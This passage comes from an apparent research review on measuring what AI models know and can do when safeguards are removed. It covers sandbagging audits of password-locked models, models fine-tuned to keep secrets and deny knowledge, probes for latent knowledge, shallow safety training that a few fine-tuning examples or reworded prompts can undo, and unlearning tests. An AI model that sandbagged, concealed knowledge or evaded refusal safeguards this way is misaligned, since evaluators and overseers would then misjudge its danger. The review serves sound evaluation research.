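The 2024 models were small by today's standards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, hiding abilities in versions of the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by underperforming, and unlike a refusal, it looks like ordinary failure. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless given a password. Another team, which didn't know how the models had been trained, had to find those two.

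Without permission to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, largely because the first team had given them odd habits such as overusing double negatives. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden performance. When the second team was allowed to fine-tune, one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

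Even then, the team got only two of the five right. The same fine-tuning sometimes improved models that hadn't been holding back, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been. Likewise, a model that does better after someone trains its refusals away may have learned the format of the test or benefited from the extra training in some other ordinary way.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) have since recovered hidden performance without retraining. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, they switched off a small fraction of the components in four models prompted to answer wrongly. This restored much of the suppressed accuracy, with little loss of accuracy when the models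 were instructed to answer honestly.

### Why evaluators remove the safeguards

A developer deciding how well to protect a model needs to know what it could do if the protection failed. Tests on the protected product can't show this, because a low score might come from the classifiers, the refusals or a lack of ability. Searching for jailbreaks helps only partly because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, people keep discovering new ones. The best result from today's prompts is therefore a minimum estimate of what prompting could draw out.

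Developers therefore test versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports tests of two such versions. Anthropic used Mythos to test cyber abilities, and those scores apply directly to Fable's weights. It used an early helpful-only version for the chemical and biological weapons tests. Those results are good evidence about the released model but not measurements of it, because the different training could have changed the model's skill as well as its willingness to help.

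A model may still perform below its ability after its refusals are removed, as the helpful-only version's occasional hesitation over biology tasks suggests. Evaluators can easily spot and discard an open refusal, but they might not notice when an answer is worse than the model could have given. Such answers would lower the score, and the developer could then underestimate the danger.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse could teach it to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if the training penalises only open refusals. When they tried such training on models that were already sandbagging, it did not restore the hidden performance. They recommend that developers fine-tune a model on correct examples from the test itself before trusting a low score. For dangerous subjects, this requires people who can write correct answers, and such people may be hard to find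 for the most capable models.

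## Getting an answer by prompting and reading knowledge from a model's internals

When nobody can write the correct answers needed for fine-tuning, researchers can still try other prompts or read the model's activations. What these methods can recover depends on why the model isn't giving a true answer.

### Four reasons for not getting a true answer

The most familiar reason is refusal. Rewording the request often gets around it, as Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5.

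A model's answers can also differ from what it has learned. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B on replies that suit a female user. The resulting model gives health and lifestyle advice meant for women, but when asked about the user's gender, it answers that it has no such information. Prompting can sometimes produce the true answer from such a model, but the user first has to suspect that the original answer is false.

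Sometimes a model represents the right answer but almost never produces it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but Gemma's most likely answer by far was "BMW", which makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "Volvo", which also counted as correct, a probability of about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet a formula applied to its activations ranked "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer. Repeating the question helps little in such a case. Asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct works better, though not perfectly.

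Finally, the model may lack the knowledge needed to answer. Before Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned it, Gemma had no information about the user's gender and did no better than chance on questions that depended on gender. Only a prompt that stated the user's gender could help. With such a prompt, the original model did about as well as the fine-tuned one, but the knowledge came from the prompt.

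These cases are hard to distinguish by the answers alone. For example, the original model could truthfully write "I have no information about your gender", but the same sentence is false when the fine-tuned model writes it.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check its answers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

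Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering somehow. Intuitively, it contains information about the tampering, but it outputs only a video of a diamond.

The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

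- The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer.

If the people labelling the training cases make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers in training and receive the same penalty. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and so gets the lower penalty.

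This is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they don't claim it would produce a human simulator. They deliberately set a strict standard and reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure.

Neither reporter refuses to answer, so willingness to answer doesn't guarantee truthfulness. A jailbreak prompt or further training can stop a chatbot from refusing, but the chatbot may still choose its answers the way its earlier training taught it to. If human raters rewarded explanations they found convincing, it may keep writing that kind of explanation, even on subjects the raters didn't understand.

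### Decoding information and using it

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model has encoded is to ask it in some form. The diamond example shows why people might want to look inside the model instead. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, describes the aim as telling apart cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay and cases where it predicts tampering, even though the footage looks the same in both.

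One difficulty with reading a model's internals is that a researcher may be able to calculate a fact from the activations even if the model makes no use of it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. Information is decodable if an outside reader can recover it from the activations. The model uses the information if its behaviour depends on it, which researchers can test by changing the information and seeing whether the output changes.

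If a refusing model "has" dangerous knowledge only in the sense that someone can decode it from the model's internals, a user who gets past the refusal may still not get a good answer.

### A search for consistent answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without giving any correct answers to the model or to the program that reads its internals. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

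The researchers take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". They run the model on both versions and record its activations. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average for all "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two versions would be the last word. They then train a linear probe, the same kind of weighted sum as in Anthropic's newer classifiers, to convert the activations for each version into a probability that it is true. For each question, the training tries to minimise this loss:

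L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true, respectively. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always returning 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Two values of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Swapping all the probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can sort answers into two groups but does not show which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score.

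Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the unsupervised probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' answers when prompted were right 67.2% of the time, after adjusting for any general bias toward one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised probes missed a good deal of the available information. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others with quite different subjects, which makes it less likely that they had learned a quirk of a single dataset.

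Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several questions answered wrongly. Most models stayed about as accurate, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They found that a prefix of *correct* answers had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have done badly because the prompts were unusual, and not because it was giving answers that differed from what it represented internally. They also hadn't tested a model that was actively lying.

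### What the probe may have found instead

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Suppose h(q) sorts questions into two groups, giving 1 for one group and 0 for the other, on any basis at all. Set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). Then:

L = [h(q) − h(q)]² + 0 = 0

The second term is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. A probe that sorted questions by whether they had an even number of letters would therefore get the same perfect loss as one that sorted them by truth. The proof shows only that the loss allows such probes, not that training would find them or that a linear probe could always express them.

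Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, by having them sort film reviews into positive and negative. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. Simpler methods that don't look for consistency also found the added word.

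"Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to appear this way in practice, so the researchers also ran more realistic experiments. In one, the prompt describes a character called Alice who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other subjects. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

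This resembles the problem with the human simulator. Someone who believes the diamond is safe will also deny that it is gone, so a representation of that person's beliefs is as consistent as a representation of the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the views of many kinds of people, because this helps predict what those people write. Adding more consistency requirements may therefore not solve the problem.

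They also question their own interpretation of another experiment, in which Alice states her opinion of each review and the probes predict that opinion. The probes might only be detecting whether the words "positive" and "negative" match in two places in the prompt. If so, the result would be poor evidence that Chinchilla represents Alice's beliefs, but the objection to Burns and colleagues would still hold, because a match between two words isn't knowledge about the review either.

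*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the weakness slightly differently. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, and the original method implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is between true and false.

Probes trained on labelled examples avoided these mistakes in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But people can label only the questions they can answer themselves, which is also why they couldn't train the reporter on subtle tampering.

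Burns and colleagues showed that a probe of a model's internals can often decode something correlated with the right answers. They measured the probe's accuracy but didn't test whether changing the direction it found would change what the model wrote.

### Facts that models recognise but don't state

Gekhman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their probe on labelled answers and comparing several possible answers to the same question. For each question they calculated:

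K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The score can come from the model's observable probabilities or from its activations, so the researchers can compare the two. The Volvo example had two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was right and measuring the probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

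The researchers repeated this with three open-weight models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly, and took care that the training didn't reveal any of the tested facts. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best observable score. They call this difference hidden knowledge.

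The average combines very different results, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, so the size of the gap in today's leading models is unknown.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of the questions. If the models had produced those correct answers, picking the probe's top-ranked answer would have found them. Using the probe to choose among the answers the models did produce improved accuracy by a relative 12% over their ordinary answers. Including the missing correct answers would have raised the improvement to about 52%.

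The probe results are good evidence that correct answers can be decoded from the model's internals, but they don't show that the model uses what the probe reads. The models' better performance when Gekhman and colleagues asked them to check an answer is closer to evidence of use, because the models' own output then depended on something that separated right answers from wrong ones.

Such hidden knowledge is also of limited use to an attacker, because the probe can rank "Volvo Buses" first only if someone has already put it on the list. The probe could help a person choose between a few known options, but it wouldn't write a procedure that neither the person nor the model could produce. A model that fails after its refusals are removed may therefore contain relevant information and still be unable to give the answer.

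### Secrets trained into a model

Researchers usually can't be sure what an ordinary model knows, so Cywiński and colleagues trained specific knowledge into models. Besides the models that know the user's gender, they trained some to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and another to follow encoded instructions without revealing them.

The researchers first checked that each model used its secret. When the hint-giving models could choose any word to hint at, they tended to choose the secret one. The gender models picked the answers that suited the user's gender, on questions that contained no clue to it. All of them did far better than the original models and about as well as an original model with the secret written in its prompt. This is evidence that the models used the secret, not just that it could be decoded from their internals.

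The researchers then had a smaller language model, the auditor, guess each secret. The most successful prompting methods started a piece of text and had the secret-keeping model continue it. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instructions. They worked much worse for the secret word, probably because training had strongly suppressed that word. Asking in a more cunning way had limited success because the researchers had trained the models to resist it.

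Reading the activations also helped the auditor, though less. One method takes the activations partway through the model's computation and converts them into the words that would be most likely if the computation ended there. When a gender model denied knowing anything about the user, this method sometimes produced clearly feminine words. The same readings from the original model generally didn't help the auditor, so the signal must have come from the added training. The readings don't prove that the model used those activations to produce its advice.

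The activations were less informative when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The researchers think a model can decline such a question without retrieving the secret. Similarly, if a model refuses to explain a piece of chemistry and its activations show no sign of the chemistry, it may know the chemistry but have refused without retrieving it.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the gender and secret-word models without mixing in unrelated conversations. Signs of the secrets then appeared almost everywhere in those models' activations, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Secrets that a model picks up during normal training may be harder to read than ones added in a single round of fine-tuning.

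### Changing what a model represents

The clearest tests of whether a model uses a concept represented inside it come from Gurnee and colleagues (2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they changed particular concepts inside several Claude models and observed the effect on the models' answers. A representation is "verbalizable" if the model can put the concept into words, even if it doesn't.

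A language model processes text through a series of steps called layers. For each layer, the researchers estimated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output, now or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives them a table of numbers, J, which they use to convert activations h into a score for every token:

scores(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into tokens, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the results into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output.

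In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scores highly in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced only the "spider" part of the activations with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

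The researchers compared this swap with one that replaced the answer directly, to check whether the "ant" part already contained some of "6". Changing the animal took effect noticeably earlier in the model's layers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

The same kind of experiment shows that decoding alone can mislead. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for the language of the passage, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in every task, so reading them alone could not have shown that changing the word would affect only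 some of the tasks.

A method for reading a model's internals can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no number for the width appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model must have had some information about the width in both cases, but the method could read it only when the task required the model to report the number or reason with it.

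Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into two parts. The part their method could read made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping in the same part from another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. Probes like those described earlier can read from either part, so a probe could predict a fact accurately while drawing mostly on activations that have little effect on what the model says.

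A more basic limitation for dangerous knowledge is that the method, in its standard form, finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. It might show that a refusing model represents the name of a chemical, but not whether the model could write working instructions for making that chemical.

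## The argument that refused knowledge is still in the model

Removing a model's refusals and then asking it for the instructions is a more direct test than reading its activations. If the answer is correct, it is natural to conclude that the model knew it all along. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A model acquires its knowledge in pretraining.
2. Refusal training changes whether the model voices that knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place.
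3. After someone removes the refusals, the model gives correct answers that the removal did not supply.
4. Therefore the knowledge was in the model while it was refusing.

The argument depends mostly on the correct answers. If a model gives a correct answer after its refusals are removed, and nothing in the removal could have supplied it, the answer must have come from the model, whatever happened during training. The claims about pretraining and refusal training are needed to predict what would happen with untested models and subjects. Microsoft relied on that kind of prediction when it claimed that most generative models know how to make firebombs.

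### Where the knowledge comes from

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after finding that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. They concluded that later training mostly teaches a model which format to use with people. Critics replied that on many tasks a model keeps improving through a lot of further training, which would be odd if it already had the ability.

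Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of this dispute on vague terms. They replace "knowledge" with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model's weights θ

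I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

I is the information that the model contains about the task. A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If a short program can solve them using the model's weights, the weights must supply the rest of the information. The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure covers both fine-tuning and prompting. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

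The researchers tried this on maths, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion weights. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes produced strong performance. But when the starting model had only been pretrained, getting the best performance could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Models that had also been post-trained needed far shorter programs. Pretraining therefore made the performance possible, and post-training made it much easier to reach. A gigabyte can hold a great deal of information, so when a program has to be that long, it is hard to argue that the pretrained model already had the ability.

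Program length is also a less reliable guide for a single dangerous answer than for a broad skill. A file of 151 kilobytes is too small to hold general mathematical ability, but it can hold roughly 25,000 words of plain text, which is plenty for a detailed set of instructions. If a model answers correctly after a small change, we still have to check whether the change contained the answer.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the style that assistant training gives a model from everything else. They trained only the last step of the base Llama 2 models to imitate the chat versions. This step turns a model's final activations into scores for each token.

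In one test, the smaller base model gave harmful answers to 66% of the harmful requests, while the chat version and the adjusted base model gave none. On school maths problems, the base model scored 3.7%, the adjusted one 14.0% and the chat version 23.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, the adjustment recovered 58% of the chat version's gains in maths and 78% of its gains in truthfulness.

In one of the maths problems, the models had to find the total cost of several dozen pastries. The base model only added up the prices per dozen. The adjusted model multiplied each price by the number of dozens, as the chat version did, but made a mistake in the sum and answered $894 instead of $694. It had picked up the chat version's orderly layout without its reliable arithmetic. So the chat version's training had apparently taught it some maths, or at least made its maths more dependable.

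This is a good objection to the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and it is probably stronger for current models, whose abilities depend more on post-training than Llama 2's did. But it does little to weaken the conclusion, because anything a model learned in assistant training is also in the model before anyone removes its refusals. A safer version of the argument would be only that the model acquired the knowledge before the removal. The objection matters more to developers who rely on data filtering, since they could keep a fact out of pretraining and then accidentally teach it to the model later.

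For simple facts, the original claim holds up better. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced some of its activations with those from the matching true statement about Paris. If the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", those activations carried the relevant fact. The locations of these activations were almost identical before and after post-training. In the Llama models, the correlation between the base and post-trained results was about 0.98 or higher on every set of statements.

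They also copied activations between the two versions. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to have preserved the old representations of facts and added new ones. However, these were facts about cities, number sizes and Spanish vocabulary, and a working chemistry procedure requires many facts in the right order.

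### What refusal training changes

Refusal training could in principle delete an ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that fine-tuning deletes abilities, using models small enough to examine in detail. In one experiment, they pretrained a model mostly to count the letter *a* in strings of letters, then fine-tuned it to count *b* in strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model seems to have learned to count the *a*s and add one, which always gave the right answer. It no longer gave the number of *a*s, but the researchers could restore that ability by deleting between 5 and 15 of its neurons.

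They call the added part a "wrapper", a thin layer over an ability that is still there. They did not always find one, because fine-tuning with larger adjustments to the weights sometimes changed the underlying computation as well. Fine-tuning therefore *rarely* alters old abilities in these models, and whether it does depends on how the training is done.

A second experiment used models that write short stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned some of them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same last round of training to a model that had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining. With one of the fine-tuning methods, both models started from the same point:

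| Steps of training to write twists | Stories with a twist, model that had learned twists and been trained to stop | Stories with a twist, model that had never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

At the start, a reader could not have told the two models apart by their stories. The suppressed ability to write twists then came back much faster than the other model could learn it. By 3,000 steps the difference had gone, because the other model had learned to write twists too. An ability that appears after very little training was therefore probably already in the model, but one that takes a lot of training to appear may be new.

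These models were tiny, and avoiding plot twists isn't the same as refusing a request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied refusals in ordinary chat models. They took harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and measured how differently a chat model and its base model would continue that answer at each position:

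D(k) = KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the answer before position k, π gives each model's probabilities for the next token, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D(k) was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began an answer.

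The first words of a model's answer strongly affect the rest. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers made it start its answers with a short apology and refusal, this fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by refusing usually goes on refusing. Safety training could therefore greatly reduce harmful answers just by making models likely to begin with a refusal.

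Qi and colleagues also explain why training might stop there. People who write example conversations don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what follows such an opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a related explanation, based on how a model generates each token from the text so far.

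If safety training barely changes the later parts of an answer, it is unlikely to have erased the knowledge needed to write them. But to compare the models at the 50th token, the researchers gave both of them the first 49 tokens of a harmful answer written by another model, and continuing such an answer is easier than producing it from nothing. They also scored the models' own answers for harmfulness, not accuracy, and an answer can be harmful even if its chemistry is wrong.

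Researchers still treat shallow safety training as a common weakness. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that as few as ten fine-tuning examples can undo it, and calls deeper training an open challenge. Two methods have made some progress. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested training a model in stages, and measured how strongly the model then avoided unsafe text at each position. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 with staged training, where higher is safer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before it decides how to reply, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. Neither result shows that a model has lost any knowledge, because a model can be unlikely to write something at position 80 and still have the knowledge to write it.

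The training method also affects where refusal appears inside the model. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, each in three ways. When the training examples included reasoning about whether a request was safe, the internal signal associated with refusal grew gradually through the layers in two of the models. With the other methods, it peaked in the middle layers.

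None of the three methods managed to spread refusal widely through the network while also preserving general ability and keeping the model's behaviour easy to correct with small edits. A loss of general ability is a problem for the argument, because it means the training changed more than the model's willingness to answer. The training could also have damaged some of the refused knowledge, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test for that.

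There is better evidence that models keep track of harmfulness separately from whether they refuse, so a model that has stopped refusing may still recognise a harmful request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent the two at different points while processing a request, and that the two do not always agree. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), signs that a model recognises harmful content grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer.

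*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against concluding from this separation that refusal is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model. Finding the parts of a network that control some refusals in some models supports the view that those refusals are modular, but it doesn't show that safety training only adds a filter.

### Base models that refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on an online forum, reports that base models refuse some requests, which suggests that refusal does not come entirely from refusal training. The base models tested refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, assistant training seemed to strengthen a mechanism that was already in the base model.

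These refusals may come from other chatbots. Web pages written since ChatGPT's release contain many examples of assistants declining requests, and a model that learns to predict such pages also learns to predict the refusals. *Base LLMs refuse too* treats LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data came from before the release, as an exception to the pattern. A commenter on the post suggested another cause, that the developers of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 had not trained them on unfiltered web text. Models called "base models" may therefore be less raw than the name implies.

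Base models can also fail to give a harmful answer even when they don't refuse. Before Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse, it gave unsafe answers to only 33.3% of the prompts in one of their tests. Some of its other responses may have been refusals, and others may have continued the prompt without answering it.

Du and colleagues found that base and chat models differ more than the forum post might suggest. The internal pattern associated with truth was very similar in the two, but the pattern associated with refusal was not. Refusal training probably builds on what pretraining taught the model about refusals and changes it considerably.

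This is consistent with the claim that refused knowledge is still in the model, since a model can learn from the same web pages both how to do something and that assistants decline to explain it. But asking the base model can't settle whether a chat model's missing answer comes from refusal training, because the base model may decline as well.

### Whether the removal supplied the answer

A prompt that only reframes a request adds very little information, so the knowledge in a correct technical answer must come mostly from the model. Further training is harder to judge. If someone removes a model's refusals by training it on hundreds of answered chemistry questions, the model may also learn some chemistry from the answers.

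Research on unlearning, the attempt to delete knowledge from a finished model, has produced a good way to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Earlier, researchers often tested this by retraining the model on the deleted facts and measuring how quickly they came back. But Jain and colleagues' stories show that a model can also learn such things from scratch, so the result depends on what counts as quick.

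Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by never retraining the model on the facts they test. Their relearning test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on some of the facts.
4. Test it on the others.

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and unlearning reduces this to 30%. Researchers then retrain it on half the facts, and its accuracy on the other half rises to 70%. Unlearning had cost it 50 percentage points, and it got 40 of them back:

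(70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80% of the loss recovered

The retraining data contained none of the answers to those questions. The simplest explanation is that unlearning had trained the model not to state any of these facts, and that retraining it to state half of them reversed this for the rest.

This test works only if the two halves are independent. If the facts were birth years, everyone in the set had a twin, and the researchers put one twin in each half, retraining on the first half would teach the model the answers to the second. Accuracy on the second half might then rise from 30% to 70% even if the model had lost all the original facts, because it could copy each date from one twin to the other. If the people are unrelated, one person's birth year doesn't help the model predict another's, so copying can't explain a rise in accuracy.

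Deeb and Roger count a fact as deleted only if the model's weights no longer contain information about it. For example, a model learns that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but it would have learned 1949 if that had been the year. Unlearning has removed the date only if the weights afterwards would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the true answer, and I is the amount of information that one gives about the other.

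Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a general knowledge benchmark, and questions on hazardous subjects from which they had removed overlapping items. Each set had five parts of 157 questions, four for retraining and one for testing. They applied unlearning to plain statements of the facts but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They tried three unlearning methods: reversing the usual training on the unwanted facts, disrupting the model's activations when those facts came up, and training it on wrong answers.

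Retraining brought accuracy on the untouched facts back close to its original level with all three methods. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of at least 88%, which is the retrained model's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. This rate can be higher than the share of the loss recovered. In the example above, if the original model stayed at 80%, the recovery rate would be 70/80, or 87.5%, although only 80% of the loss came back. With four options per question, a model that had forgotten everything could score 25% by guessing, and its recovery rate would still be 31%. An advantage of dividing by the retrained original's accuracy is that both models have had the same practice with multiple-choice questions.

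Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one case, the researchers applied it so heavily that the model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing, but retraining still brought back the facts they had tried to remove. Poor performance after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

The test can also give the opposite result. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach a model invented birth years, then applied unlearning. With these facts, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, although they tried only one set of such facts.

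A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence than a success, because unlearning might hide each fact in its own way, so that retraining on some doesn't release the rest. To check for this problem, Deeb and Roger trained a model to withhold certain people's birth years while still giving other people's. They kept the withheld years in the weights by storing them in the first half of the network's layers and applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the withheld years was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining, so retraining did recover hidden facts in this case, but more natural kinds of hiding might be harder to undo.

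Deeb and Roger studied unlearning, not refusal training, so their result is only indirect evidence that refused knowledge is still in the model. Unlearning mostly failed to remove facts learned in pretraining. It would be surprising if refusal training regularly removed facts that methods designed to remove them left behind.

The relearning test also covers only facts, not skills. Researchers can split historical dates into independent halves, but not programming, because practice on one program helps with the next. If a model writes working exploits after fine-tuning on code examples removes its refusals, the test can't show how much of the skill it had before. In such cases, the best evidence that the skill was already there is that very few examples bring it out. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, a single demonstration unlocked most of the hidden performance.

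### A model that never learned the facts

It should be harder to get knowledge out of a model that never learned it than out of one in which it was only suppressed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some of them on data with certain parts of biology filtered out. The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted what the researchers call "proxy" knowledge, scientific facts related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves.

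Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. The stricter version removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final part and kept some of them, so it removed only 4.96% there. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

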